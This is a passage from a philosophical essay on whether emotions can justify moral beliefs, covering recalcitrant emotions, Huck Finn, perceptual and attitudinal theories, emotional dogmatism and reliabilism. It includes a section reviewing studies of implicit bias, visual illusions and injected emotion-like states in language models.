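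Fiona, Adrian and Hume's prisoner all judge correctly and feel wrongly. The best-known case of the opposite is Huck in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Jonathan Bennett made the case famous among moral philosophers in 1974. Huck is a white boy in the slave-owning South who is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. He grew up believing that slaves are property, so he thinks he is helping to steal from Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in. As he sets off, Jim calls him the best friend he has ever had. When Huck meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't go through with it, and he lies to protect Jim. He concludes that he is too weak to do what is right, not that slavery is wrong.

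Huck could meet Brady's requirement by changing either his feelings or his judgement. If he had changed his feelings to match his judgement, he would have become a worse person. Tappolet's solution can be misused in the same way, because a plastic disposition can change for the worse. A judgement does not automatically have more authority than an emotion that conflicts with it.

Bennett thinks that principles and sympathies should check each other, and that Huck's principles badly needed checking. But he treats Huck's sympathy as a natural feeling for a friend, not as an insight into why it would be wrong to betray him. On this reading, Huck is rather lucky that his feelings lead him to do the right thing.

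The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. In her view, his time on the raft with Jim has taught him to see Jim as a person much like himself, even though he never puts this into words. His reluctance to betray Jim is a response to Jim's humanity, which is what would make betraying him wrong. If Arpaly is right, Huck has noticed something morally important that his explicit beliefs leave out.

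Arpaly's reading fits the perceptual theory but does not require it. Huck may have noticed that Jim hopes, grieves and jokes as he does, and felt sympathy as a result. His sympathy would then be an effect of his moral insight rather than its source.

Another difficulty is that Huck has feelings on both sides, because he also feels guilty about helping Jim. If the justification thesis is true, his guilt gives him some justification for believing that he is doing wrong. The case shows that an emotion can be right when a considered judgement is wrong, but not how Huck, or anyone like him, could tell which of his emotions to believe.

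### What would count as recalcitrance in an AI

AI systems often give answers that do not fit together, and it is tempting to compare them with Fiona. But most inconsistency is not recalcitrance. If someone says on Monday that frogs are harmless and on Tuesday that they are dangerous, she has only changed her mind or been careless. Fiona holds a settled view, and her fear persists in spite of it. An AI system would have to meet three conditions to be in a comparable position:

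1. It relies on two sources of information, as Fiona relies on her fear to warn her and on her studies to learn about frogs.
2. The two sources conflict about the same thing.
3. The conflict persists after correction. The system accepts that one source is wrong, and that source continues to present things as it did before.

The first condition is hard to meet when one of the sources is supposed to be an emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a language model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a character in a story. A model writing about a girl frightened by a harmless frog might represent both her fear and the frog's harmlessness, but the fear would be the girl's rather than the model's.

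Many models reject stereotypes but still behave as though they held them. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard tests. For example, when a question did not give enough information to answer it without a stereotype, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time.

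The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair social groups with good or bad words. They gave each model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words about weddings and offices, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. They scored each answer by adding the share of Julia's words that fitted the stereotype to the share of Ben's words that did, then subtracting 1. A score of 1 means every word went to the stereotypical name, and 0 means there was no pattern. The models were biased on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black".

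The associations were also related to the models' decisions. Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which of them should lead one on management, and it tended to give Ben the management workshop. Across many such tasks, the odds of a discriminatory choice were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in the association score. This is some evidence that the associations are connected to what the model does, as the first condition requires. However, GPT-4 gave both the association and the decision in response to the same prompt, so the first answer may have influenced the second.

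The other two conditions are more of a problem. GPT-4 rejects the claim that women are bad at managing people, but writing "Ben" after "management" does not contradict that rejection when it has been told to choose a name for every word. The experiment also included no correction. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to check its own answers, it mostly failed to notice any bias. Unlike Fiona, who knows that her fear is mistaken, GPT-4 had not judged its associations to be mistaken. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their scores directly with human implicit bias.

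Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a likely reason why the models' stated views did not prevent the associations. They compared Llama 3 models before and after the training that makes a model safer and more helpful. The training reduced biased answers to direct questions about race from about 50% to 8%, but increased biased pairings of words with "black" and "white" from 64% to 91%. The internal activity of a smaller Llama 3 model showed that the trained version mostly represented "black" and "white" in the pairing task as colours rather than races. This seems to be why its training against racism had little effect on the task. When the researchers made the model represent the words as races, biased answers fell from 97% to 71%.

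This makes the case look less like Fiona's, since she knows that the animal she fears is a frog. The trained model is more like someone who knows that a certain kind of mushroom is safe but fears the one in front of her without recognising it as that kind.

It also matters whether the associations persist when a model has a chance to think. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave models the same word test for fifteen of the stereotypes, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

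| Model family | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The associations mostly disappeared in Claude and GPT, whereas we would expect a recalcitrant state to persist. The GPT comparison used two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference. The associations persisted in Gemini and Llama, but those models may have reasoned without ever concluding that the associations were wrong.

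Apsel and Jones also tested words like "cause", which is neutral in itself but often appears near words for bad things, such as "damage". The models rated these words as about as pleasant as words like "restore", but still paired them with unpleasant words. Reasoning did not reduce this effect. This does not show persistence against better judgement, because the two answers do not conflict. "Cause" can be a neutral word and still appear mostly near words for bad things.

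The language of human psychology can make these results seem closer to recalcitrance than they are. In people, "implicit" usually refers to automatic reactions and "explicit" to controlled ones. In work on language models, the words mainly distinguish indirect tests from direct questions, as *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) notes. Two tests can give different results without there being two sources inside the model. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports a good example of mere inconsistency. Three quarters of the models it covers described themselves as more altruistic than they were in their choices, and their scores on a word-association test did not predict those choices. These findings don't suggest that a model had accepted a correction and was unable to act on it.

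### Visual illusions and injected emotions

The closest parallel so far involves the Müller-Lyer illusion itself. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, showed new drawings of 25 illusions to two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Sonnet almost never gave the illusory answer when asked which line *is* longer, but the illusory answers returned when the question was which line *looks* longer, even if the prompt had just stated that the lines were the same length. After being told the truth, Sonnet with reasoning turned on chose the illusory side in 85% of the answers that named a side.

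The models might have recognised famous pictures and repeated what people say about them. To test this, Watanabe also drew each illusion with the misleading parts reversed, so that the other line should look longer, and control versions with those parts removed. For 16 of the 25 illusions, Sonnet's answers depended on the misleading parts even after he told it the truth. In another test, he falsely told the models that the line that should look shorter was slightly longer. Sonnet usually agreed with such statements about the control drawings, but not about the illusions.

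But for five of the figures, including the Kanizsa triangle, models reported the illusion in the control drawings too, so they were probably relying on recognition in those cases. Watanabe also allows that the models may simply have learnt how people describe such pictures. A model could then correctly say how a picture looks without the picture looking any way to it. Still, Sonnet could use its vision to detect real differences of 10% in similar drawings, and it gave different answers about how the lines looked and how they were. This comes close to meeting all three conditions, but for vision rather than emotion.

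Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether an emotion-like state in an AI persists against the system's own judgement. Two experiments from 2026 come close. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, a language model first went through a threatening scene in an abandoned warehouse district. The researchers later put the associated fear state back into the model's internal activity while it considered other places. The model then rated a quiet street after sunset as more threatening, but its rating of a marketplace it had previously encountered as safe did not rise. This looks a little like fear spreading from one place to another. However, the fear state did not conflict with the model's judgement, because the model had no settled view that the street was safe.

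In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a state corresponding to pain into several models and found that the models did not report it. The state was still present just before the models gave their reports, when a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy from their internal activity. An internal state can therefore persist in a model without appearing in its self-reports, though failing to report pain is different from judging that nothing is wrong.

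A direct test could combine parts of these experiments. Researchers could produce the fear state, give the model good evidence that the street is safe, and check that it uses this evidence when it plans a route. They could then see whether the fear state persisted and still affected other choices, such as how often the model stopped to look for threats. They would also need a control in which the model only describes a frightened character. If the state persisted only there, the model would be telling a story about someone like Fiona.

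## The objection that emotions need reasons of their own

If you ask an onlooker why she is indignant at the toddler's punishment, she will probably say that he is very young and dropped his ice cream by accident. If she has no answer at all, you may start to doubt that her indignation makes sense. But if you ask her why she sees a poppy as blue, she can only tell you something about eyes and light. Several philosophers think that this difference undermines the comparison between emotion and the senses. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

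1. It makes sense to ask someone why she is indignant, and to expect an answer that justifies her indignation.
2. It does not make sense to ask someone to justify seeing a poppy as blue.
3. Justification cannot start with a state that itself needs reasons.
4. So the justification for believing that an act is unjust cannot start with indignation, as the justification for believing that a poppy is blue can start with seeing it.

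Deonna and Teroni (2012), in *From Justified Emotions to Justified Evaluative Judgements*, support the argument with two short conversations. If someone asks why you think there is a yellow station wagon in the street, "I see one" is normally a good answer and settles the question. If someone asks why you think a remark was offensive, "I'm angry at it" is an odd answer, and even a person who accepts it is likely to ask why you are angry.

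A "why" question can also be a request for causes. In an example from *How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes* (Müller, 2017), Sam is angry about something Sally said. He may be angry partly because he has drunk too much, but that is not his reason. His reason is something about the remark, and if the remark was deliberately provocative, his reason also justifies his anger. Seeing has causes too, so the objection is only about reasons.

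### Whether every emotion needs a reason

Mitchell, in *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, denies that it always makes sense to ask someone to justify an emotion. Nobody asks a woman crying at a relative's funeral why she is sad about the death. An acquaintance who meets her afterwards might ask why she is sad, but only to learn what had happened. Once he knew, he would not ask her to justify her sadness. Mitchell thinks this is because her grief expresses the more personal fact that this death is a loss to her, and not merely because we all know that such deaths are bad.

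Still, the question may be out of place only because everyone at the funeral can already answer it. The reason for someone's indignation is rarely so obvious. The parent at the ice cream stand might ask the onlooker why she is indignant, and he could reasonably expect an answer.

Mitchell accepts that most emotions invite the question, and says this is because they can go wrong in more ways than the senses can. To fear a thing is to experience it as dangerous *to you*, so you can be wrong about the thing or about how it could affect you. A house spider is dangerous to flies but not usually to people. Emotions also involve a feeling for or against their object, which is another possible source of error. On this account, we ask people to explain their emotions because there are more possible errors to rule out, and an emotion could still justify a belief when nothing has gone wrong. But we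 want the onlooker to tell us what was wrong with the punishment. If we only wanted to rule out distortion, it would be enough for her to say that she had slept well and had no grudge against the parent.

Mitchell notes that you can also ask why someone has certain perceptions, such as seeing a smile as malicious. This would support Yip's comparison of emotions to high-level perception. But the natural answer describes the smiling person's eyes and mouth, so someone who sees malice in a smile also seems to rely on something more basic.

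Milona rejects the first premise. Since he treats reasons for an emotion as reasons to bring it about, he can say that, strictly speaking, no one is angry for a reason. He grants that this conflicts with how people talk. His view also fits the onlooker badly, because when she says that it was an accident, she is not giving a reason to make herself indignant. If Milona replies that she is giving a reason to *believe* that the punishment is unjust, then her belief seems to rest on that reason, and it is unclear what her indignation contributes.

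### Emotions as stand-ins for evidence

Michael Brady concludes that an emotion is never real evidence for a belief about value. *Emotional Insight*, Monteleone's review of Brady's 2013 book of the same name, explains the view with the example of a lion. The lion's claws and teeth make it dangerous, and they are also the evidence that it is. Once you have noticed them, your fear gives you no further reason to think the lion is dangerous. Until then, your fear can take their place. Brady calls emotions "useful stand-ins or surrogates for genuine reasons".

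At the ice cream stand, the evidence would be the child's age, the accident and the harshness of the punishment. If the onlooker becomes indignant before she has worked out what is wrong, she can rely on the feeling for the moment. But any justification she has comes from that evidence.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because something can be evidence at first and become unnecessary later. If a neighbour tells you the wheelbarrow is in the shed and you then see it there, you no longer need his word, but you were still justified in relying on it before you looked.

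Brady's other argument starts from a popular account of evaluative concepts, in which calling a dog dangerous partly means that fear of the dog is appropriate. Anyone who treats fear as evidence of danger is then treating fear as evidence that fear is appropriate, and Brady doubts that an emotion can justify itself in this way. Similarly, if "unjust" partly means "deserving indignation", the onlooker cannot show that the punishment deserves indignation by pointing out that she is indignant.

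Mitchell replies that the indignant person's reason is how the punishment appears to her in her indignation, not the fact that she is indignant. When an emotion makes sense to us, we experience our approval or disapproval as a fitting response to something in the object. Someone with a phobia of spiders may not experience this, since his revulsion may seem to him to be just a reaction that spiders trigger. Mitchell's reply explains how an emotion could be evidence of something other than itself. But a bigot's contempt may also feel entirely fitting to him, so the reply does not establish how far we should trust such appearances.

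Brady thinks that emotions are valuable mainly because they hold our attention and so make us look for evidence. An emotion starts with a quick and crude evaluation that we feel we need to justify, so we look for features that would make it correct. In this way we can come to *understand* a value, which for Brady means grasping why a thing has it, not just knowing that it does. Suppose the onlooker keeps thinking about the scene and realises that she is bothered less by the shouting than by the fact that the boy could not help dropping his ice cream. She may then find it easier to recognise the same injustice when an employer docks a waiter's pay for slipping on a wet floor. Seeing a poppy as blue does not make us look for reasons in this way, so Brady thinks that the perceptual theory underestimates what we can learn from emotions.

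Monteleone agrees that emotions can help in this way, but doubts that they aim at understanding by their nature. When a dangerous driver gets angry at being honked at, his anger helps him blame somebody else rather than find out who was at fault. Angry people can also be ingenious at finding evidence that they are right. The wish to understand may therefore have to come from the person, and Monteleone asks how emotions could help someone who does not already have some understanding to guide those emotions. This criticism seems fair, because if the onlooker already dislikes the parent, her indignation may only keep her attention on whatever makes him look cruel.

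### Emotions as attitudes

Deonna and Teroni agree that emotions need reasons, but they think that an emotion supported by good reasons can justify a belief about value. They also have a different theory of what emotions are, which they introduce in *In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?* by distinguishing an attitude from its content. You can believe that John speaks Swahili, or merely suppose it. The belief is correct only if he does, whereas the supposition is correct as long as it is possible that he does. The content is the same in both cases, so the difference in when they are correct must come from the attitude.

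According to Deonna and Teroni's *attitudinal theory*, emotions are related to values in the same way. If a remark amuses Maria and irritates Michelle, they have different attitudes to the same remark. Michelle's irritation is correct only if the remark is offensive, but it does not represent the remark as offensive. Deonna and Teroni think these attitudes consist in feeling your body get ready to act. In fear you feel ready to flee, freeze or attack, in anger to retaliate, and in shame to disappear from view.

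If emotions do not represent values, something else must explain how they can be justified. Deonna and Teroni say that an emotion is justified if and only if it is based on properties that the person is aware of, or seems to be aware of, and that amount to an instance of the relevant value in her situation. For example, Sam is afraid of a dog because it has big teeth and is behaving erratically. In his situation, the danger consists in those properties. There is no further fact about danger for him to detect, so his fear can be justified even if he has not judged that the dog is dangerous.

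The onlooker sees a small child, an accident and a harsh punishment. If what she sees amounts to an injustice, it justifies her indignation and the belief she forms because of it. If she were indignant only because the parent had a loud voice, her indignation would be unjustified, even if the punishment was unjust. If she had read about the incident instead of seeing it, she would also need to be justified in believing what she read.

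This is weaker than the justification thesis, because on this account having an emotion does not by itself justify anything. The onlooker's justification also depends on a moral fact. If the parent is right that this was ordinary discipline, what the onlooker saw was not an injustice, and her indignation was unjustified however carefully she looked. She may be unable to tell which of them is right.

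Deonna and Teroni accept that she could have based her belief directly on what she saw, without needing the emotion. But they describe a man who rushes out of a conference room, deeply embarrassed by subtle signs from the audience that he cannot put into words. If he thought the situation over calmly, he might overlook those signs or give them too little weight. They add that people can also overlook good reasons because of laziness or ideology. Huck Finn, who grew up believing that slaves are property, could be an example.

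### Milona's defence of the perceptual theory

Milona argues that the perceptual theory can accommodate the observations that seem to favour the attitudinal theory. Deonna and Teroni find it natural to think of fear and anger as different attitudes, like belief and desire. Milona thinks it is just as natural to compare them to sight and hearing. When you perceive a brown dog barking, you experience a single animal as both brown and barking. He takes this to suggest that sight and hearing represent things in the same way and differ only in what they represent. Fear and anger could likewise differ only in that fear represents danger and anger represents offence.

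He uses the same comparison to explain how people can have different emotions about the same thing. If Cassandra hears an ambulance and Benny sees it, they both perceive the ambulance, but she perceives its sound and he its colour. In the same way, Maria and Michelle could respond to the same remark with emotions that represent different values.

Deonna and Teroni also describe Maurice, who is no longer amused by an excellent joke because he has heard it a hundred times. He still thinks it is funny, so they conclude that only his attitude has changed. Milona points out that if you look away from a red car, you still believe it is red, but this doesn't show that your eyes never represented its colour.

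Milona then questions whether feeling ready to act is enough for an experience of value. A bouncer can feel ready to step in when a scuffle starts without anything seeming unjust to him. Deonna and Teroni would have to explain what else the onlooker's indignation involves, and it is hard to see how they could do so without saying that the punishment *seems* unjust to her.

These replies defend well the claim that emotions represent values. But they do not help with the original objection, because an emotion could represent an act as unjust and still need reasons. To answer that objection, Milona has to rely on his claim that there are no reasons for emotions.

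### Whether awareness of value comes first

Müller thinks the objection also works against Deonna and Teroni, who hold that emotions make us aware of values. Asking for someone's reasons for detecting or noticing a thing makes no more sense than asking for her reasons for seeing it. So if emotions have reasons, they are not ways of becoming aware of anything. Müller concludes that they are responses to values we are already aware of.

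Müller's main argument is based on what it makes sense to say about people's emotions. It is hard to make sense of the claim that Sam is angry about what Sally said, but that his anger has nothing to do with her remark seeming offensive to him. Müller infers that the remark's apparent offensiveness must be Sam's reason for being angry. Sam cannot respond to a reason he is unaware of, so he must have been aware of the offensiveness before he got angry. His anger therefore cannot be how he discovered it. If he was right about the remark only by luck, his anger is also right only by luck.

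In Müller's view, the onlooker's indignation is a way of acknowledging an injustice she was already aware of. She need not have judged the punishment unjust, or even noticed that she was aware of the injustice. Similarly, you can look in a drawer for your wallet, fail to notice it, and realise later that you saw it there.

People also give plain facts as their reasons for fear, such as that a dog is aggressive and has sharp teeth. Deonna and Teroni take this to show that we can respond to such facts without first being aware of any value. Müller (2021), in *In Defence of the Content-Priority View of Emotion*, replies that the same facts could make someone content if she relied on the dog to guard her property. They are reasons for fear only because they make the dog dangerous, so he thinks a frightened person must already see it as a danger. But Deonna and Teroni can agree that the teeth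 matter because they make the dog dangerous, and deny only that the person has to be aware of the danger *as* danger before she feels afraid.

Müller's 2021 paper also answers Mitchell's 2019 criticism that nobody has given a convincing account of what this prior awareness is. Mitchell argued that if a car suddenly comes at you as you are about to cross the road, you feel terror at once, without first experiencing the car as a danger. Müller answers that you may experience the danger first, but too fast to notice. He thinks you can find out afterwards that you took the car to be a threat before you felt terror, by imagining the car slower or further away and working out what frightened you. He compares this to backing away from someone who stands too close when talking, and only later realising why.

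This kind of exercise can show what your terror depended on, but not what came first. The speed of the car could have frightened you directly. Müller's argument from what we can sensibly say about anger is more persuasive, but perceptual theorists can agree that the remark must seem offensive to Sam and reply that being angry is how it seems offensive to him. Even if Müller is right, we would still need to know what makes the earlier awareness trustworthy, and we understand that awareness less well than we understand emotions.

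### How an emotion goes beyond what we see

In *Emotional Justification*, Echeverri finds a gap in accounts that justify an emotion only by its cognitive base. If the base and the emotion present a thing differently, the base is not enough to justify the emotion. The onlooker sees a child, a dropped ice cream and a harsh punishment. Someone else could see all of this and be amused, so it is unclear why seeing it should justify indignation in particular.

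Echeverri fills the gap with emotional dispositions. The onlooker may have a lasting tendency to become indignant when people suffer for accidents. This tendency and what she sees would together justify her indignation, without any inference. Deonna and Teroni also say that people learn to recognise, for example, which animals are likely to attack. But they mention this learning to explain why fear occurs, and hold that awareness of the right features is enough to justify the fear. A problem for Echeverri is that people can also learn to be indignant at the wrong things, such as children who answer back. Presumably only some dispositions can help to justify an emotion, and we would need to know which.

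The philosopher Antti Kauppinen holds that emotional experiences direct us to treat something as a reason. On this view, the onlooker's indignation would direct her to treat the accident as a reason to object to the punishment. This could explain how she gets from the plain facts to their moral importance. But she can still ask whether she *should* treat the accident as a reason, and her indignation does not seem to answer that question.

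We can see what role each view leaves for emotion by imagining a second onlooker who sees exactly what the first sees but feels nothing.

| View | What justifies the indignant onlooker's belief | What the unmoved onlooker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual theory with the justification thesis | Her indignation | The experience of the punishment as unjust |
| Brady | The features that make the punishment unjust | A temporary substitute for those features, and a prompt to look for them |
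| Deonna and Teroni | The features she sees, by way of her indignation | A response to features that she might overlook when calm |
| Müller | Her earlier awareness of the injustice | Only the acknowledgement of the injustice |
| Echeverri | What she sees, together with her emotional disposition | The immediate justification that comes with a justified emotion |
| Kauppinen | The facts, if she is right to treat them as reasons | The push to treat them as reasons |

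The perceptual theory and Echeverri's account give emotion a role of its own in justifying beliefs. For Brady, and for Deonna and Teroni, emotion mainly helps us find or respond to evidence that we could in principle have used without it. Müller gives it no role in discovering value. People defend their indignation by describing what happened, which fits Deonna and Teroni's view best. But if that view is right, the unmoved onlooker could be just as justified in believing that the punishment was unjust, provided she noticed the same things and gave them the same weight.

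## What would make a moral belief based on emotion justified

Even an onlooker who relies on what she sees rather than on her indignation has to get from the facts to a verdict. She might say that punishing the toddler is unjust because he dropped his ice cream by accident. If someone asks why that matters, she might add that it is unjust to punish people for what they can't help. But that is another moral belief, which seems to need its own support. So the regress of justification arises for moral beliefs too, and many philosophers hope that emotions can end it.

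### Where moral reasons could stop

A chain of reasons can go on forever, return to where it started, or stop. Hardly anyone thinks that people have infinitely many reasons for a belief. Coherentists accept something like a circle, because they hold that beliefs are justified when they support one another. Carter objects that on this view no experience could ever justify a belief. Suppose you hear a faint noise in a drawer, open it, and are terrified to find a cobra. You are now justified in believing that the thing in the drawer is fearsome, but you weren't before you opened it. Carter argues that this belief fits your other beliefs equally well at both times, so coherence can't explain the difference. A coherentist could reply that the belief fits much better once you also believe that the thing is a cobra. But you got that belief by looking, so experience still seems to matter.

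Foundationalists think the chain of justification stops at beliefs that are justified without support from other beliefs. Descartes wanted these foundations to be certain, and emotions rarely provide certainty. Most foundationalists now ask only that a foundational belief have adequate support, even if it could turn out to be false. Sight seems to provide such support for beliefs about colour. For moral beliefs, some philosophers appeal to rational intuition, a power to grasp that some moral claims are self-evidently true. Critics find this power mysterious. Cowan, in *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness*, sees an advantage in appealing to emotions instead, because they are familiar.

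Cowan also concedes that emotions do not end the regress completely. In one of his examples, James tells colleagues at a Christmas party intimate details about his partner, and then feels guilty. His guilt would justify him in believing that he had done wrong only if he had good reason to believe that he had told them. The guilt depends on this belief about what happened, but Cowan thinks it need not depend on any further *moral* belief, so it could still end the regress of moral reasons.

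James's guilt is less clearly independent in this way. Cowan allows that James feels guilty partly because he already thinks trust is important in a relationship. Cowan says this view of trust does not directly support the conclusion that telling his colleagues was wrong, but it seems to support that conclusion quite well. If James's guilt justifies his belief only because he is right about trust, we will want to know what justifies his view of trust.

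### Trusting how things seem

Michael Huemer's *phenomenal conservatism* gives a simple account of how a chain of reasons could stop. According to Huemer, if something seems true to you, that gives you at least some justification for believing it, which you can lose if you find reason to doubt it. Cowan compares a seeming to the feeling of being told that something is true. A seeming differs from a belief because it can persist when you know better, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal when you know they are the same length. The account is *internalist*, meaning that your justification depends on what is in your own mind and not on how often such seemings are right.

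Huemer applies the principle to perception, memory and intellectual insight. Harrison (2020), in *The prospects of emotional dogmatism*, considers extending it to emotion. On the resulting view, *emotional dogmatism*, an emotion that makes an act seem unjust to you gives you immediate justification for believing it is unjust, unless you have a reason for doubt. The onlooker would not need to know anything about how accurate her indignation had been in the past.

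However, wishes can affect how things seem. The philosopher Peter Markie describes two people panning for gold who see the same pebble, which is a gold nugget. One of them has learned to recognise gold by sight. The other has not, but he wants to find gold so badly that the pebble looks like gold to him. Phenomenal conservatism implies that both have some justification for believing the pebble is gold. Markie thinks wishful thinking can't give someone the same justification as a trained eye.

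Harrison adapts an example from Michael Brady to make the same point about emotion. An interviewer feels suspicious of a job candidate, so the candidate seems dishonest to her. The interviewer may have picked up on evasive answers, or she may be biased against women without knowing it. Since the candidate seems equally dishonest in both cases, emotional dogmatism implies that the interviewer has the same justification in both.

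A dogmatist could accept this result and say that the justification is weak and easily lost. Harrison replies with a case about forgetting. Someone wants so much to be liked that she feels joy whenever anyone remembers her name, and the joy makes being remembered seem like a very good thing for her. As long as she knows that the joy comes from wishful thinking, it does not justify her belief that being remembered is so good for her. Years later she has forgotten where the joy came from. Emotional dogmatism implies that her joy now justifies the belief, so forgetting has made her better justified. This is odd, but it may not refute dogmatism. If you forget that a newspaper once printed a hoax, it may become reasonable to trust it again, even though you know less than you did.

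Carter turns Markie's example into a dilemma. If phenomenal conservatives make their principle liberal enough to cover emotional seemings, it will be hard to exclude the wishful prospector. If they make it strict enough to exclude him, it may exclude emotions too. This is a serious risk because emotions depend on what people care about, and caring about something is similar to wishing for it. But Carter has not ruled out a stricter principle that would exclude the prospector and not the onlooker.

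### What an emotion makes us aware of

Brogaard and Chudnoff (2016) propose in *Against Emotional Dogmatism* that an experience justifies a belief immediately only if it seems to make you aware of what makes the belief true. They argue that emotions never meet this stricter condition. When you hear a siren wailing, it seems to you that a siren is wailing, and you also seem to be aware of what makes this true. But when a parking attendant sees a car next to a fire hydrant, it may look illegally parked to him even though he can't see the law that helps make it illegal. His experience justifies his belief only with the help of what he knows about parking laws.

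In their view, an emotion presents a thing as the source of changes in your body and mind. When you fear a snake, you are aware of how it looks and moves, and of your own alarm. You are not aware of its fearsomeness, because a fearsome snake *merits* your fear rather than merely causing it. Whether this snake merits fear depends on what it can do, which you can't see just by looking. Injustice, like the illegality of a parked car, seems to depend even more on facts you can't see. The onlooker can see the punishment, but whether the boy deserves it depends on what he meant to do and what a child his age can control.

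Harrison doubts that this settles the matter, since some philosophers think we do experience emotions as merited. Harrison argues instead by asking what it would mean for an emotion to make you aware of what makes an evaluative claim true. One answer is that the onlooker's indignation makes her seem aware of the injustice itself. But then the stricter principle adds nothing, because any emotion that makes an act seem unjust will also make you seem aware of its injustice. The biased interviewer would satisfy the principle too, since she seems aware of the candidate's dishonesty.

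The other answer is that the emotion has to make you aware of the ordinary facts that make the claim true. This excludes the biased interviewer, who has noticed only that the candidate is a woman. But it also excludes many emotions that seem informative. Someone in awe of a painting is rarely aware of everything that makes it beautiful. If we require only that the viewer can point vaguely to some of the painting's features, the interviewer may qualify too, because she can say there is "just something about" the candidate.

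The onlooker does better than either of them, since she can name the accident, the boy's age and the harshness of the punishment. But if her awareness of these facts justifies her belief, her indignation may add nothing to that justification.

Harrison finds a similar problem with Markie's own solution, which is that a seeming justifies a belief only if it comes from knowing how to recognise something, as the trained prospector knows how to recognise gold. This excludes the biased interviewer. But someone who knows what makes people dishonest could use that knowledge to justify her belief directly, without feeling suspicious. Harrison claims to have shown that the most promising versions of emotional dogmatism fail, but not to have refuted every possible version.

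Brogaard and Chudnoff also argue that perception can justify beliefs because it persists despite contrary evidence. They accept that fear can persist in this way too, but think it does so only when the person is irrational. This argument is weaker than their first, since Milona's example of Adrian on the glass-floored walkway suggests that a perfectly rational person's fear can persist.

Their most persuasive point is that people ordinarily look for more evidence before they trust an emotion. If you hear a noise downstairs at night and feel afraid, you listen for other noises and try to think of harmless explanations before concluding that you are in danger, even if you have no reason to distrust your fear. But if you heard a siren, it would be strangely cautious to look for more evidence before believing that there was one outside. A dogmatist can reply that checking makes sense whenever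 a mistake would be serious, even if you already have some justification for your belief. This may explain the noise at night, but we also think that people should examine their anger before they condemn someone.

A perceptual theorist can give up emotional dogmatism and still compare emotion with perception. *Emotional unreliability and epistemic defeat* points out that some philosophers are not dogmatists about perception either.

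### Counting true and false verdicts

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified only if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. This explains the difference between the two prospectors, since a trained eye usually leads to true beliefs about gold and wishful thinking does not. The account is *externalist* because you may be unable to tell from the inside whether your process is reliable. Harrison (2021), in *Affective Justification*, applies it to emotion: the onlooker's indignation can justify her belief only if forming beliefs in this way is reliable. The account also distinguishes an interviewer who responds to evasive answers from one who responds to the candidate's sex.

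A common objection to reliabilism concerns people whom a demon has deceived all their lives. Their experiences are exactly like ours, so they seem as reasonable as we are, but their beliefs are mostly false. The philosopher Alvin Goldman answers that they are justified in a weak sense, because they are not to blame for their errors, but not in the strong sense, which requires a reliable process. Similarly, a person who grew up among people with bad moral views may not be to blame for trusting her indignation, but it is not a good guide if it is usually misplaced.

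The *generality problem* is harder to answer. An episode of indignation happens only once, so it has no success rate of its own. We have to use the success rate of a more general process, which could be all emotion, all anger, this onlooker's anger, or her indignation at how people treat small children. Her anger might often be wrong, perhaps because she loses her temper in traffic, even if she is very good at noticing cruelty to children. Whether she is justified then depends on which process we choose.

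Harrison favours judging reliability by narrow processes. A dog trainer may be excellent at fearing only dangerous dogs but hopeless at every other emotion. It would be strange to say that the trainer's fear of a dangerous dog justifies nothing because the trainer is often amused by bad jokes. But the process can't be as narrow as we like. "Indignation at punishments that really are unjust" is never wrong, and a bigot could claim the same success rate on the few occasions when he happens to be right. Harrison therefore counts what the person has learned to recognise, such as aggressive dogs or sexist remarks. This limit is sensible, though it will often be hard to say exactly what someone has learned.

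### The same indignation in different surroundings

Even when we know which process to assess, its reliability depends on where the person uses it. Someone might become indignant at 80% of the wrong acts she encounters and 20% of the innocent ones, and conclude that an act is wrong whenever she is indignant at it. The table shows what happens when she encounters 1,000 acts.

| | 10% of acts are wrong | 50% of acts are wrong |
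|---|---|---|
| Wrong acts that make her indignant | 80 of 100 | 400 of 500 |
| Innocent acts that make her indignant | 180 of 900 | 100 of 500 |
| Share of her indignant verdicts that are right | 80 of 260, or about 31% | 400 of 500, or 80% |

She is equally good at telling wrong acts from innocent ones in both places. But when few acts are wrong, there are so many innocent ones that even a modest rate of error produces more false verdicts than true ones. In general, if *p* is the share of acts that are wrong, the share of her indignant verdicts that are right is

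0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)).

More than half of her indignant verdicts are correct only if more than 20% of the acts she judges are wrong. So if a justified belief has to come from a process that is mostly right, her indignation can justify her verdicts in a violent prison but not in a friendly office, even though nothing about her has changed. Since she may not know how common wrongdoing is around her, she may be unable to tell whether her verdicts are justified.

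In the office, her indignation is still evidence that an act is wrong. It raises the chance from 10% to 31%, which may be a good reason to look more closely but is not enough to conclude that someone has done wrong.

The generality problem returns here in another form. Suppose she also concludes that an act is innocent whenever she is not indignant. Counting these verdicts, she is right 80% of the time overall in both places, even though most of her accusations in the office are false.

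### Whose emotions are reliable enough

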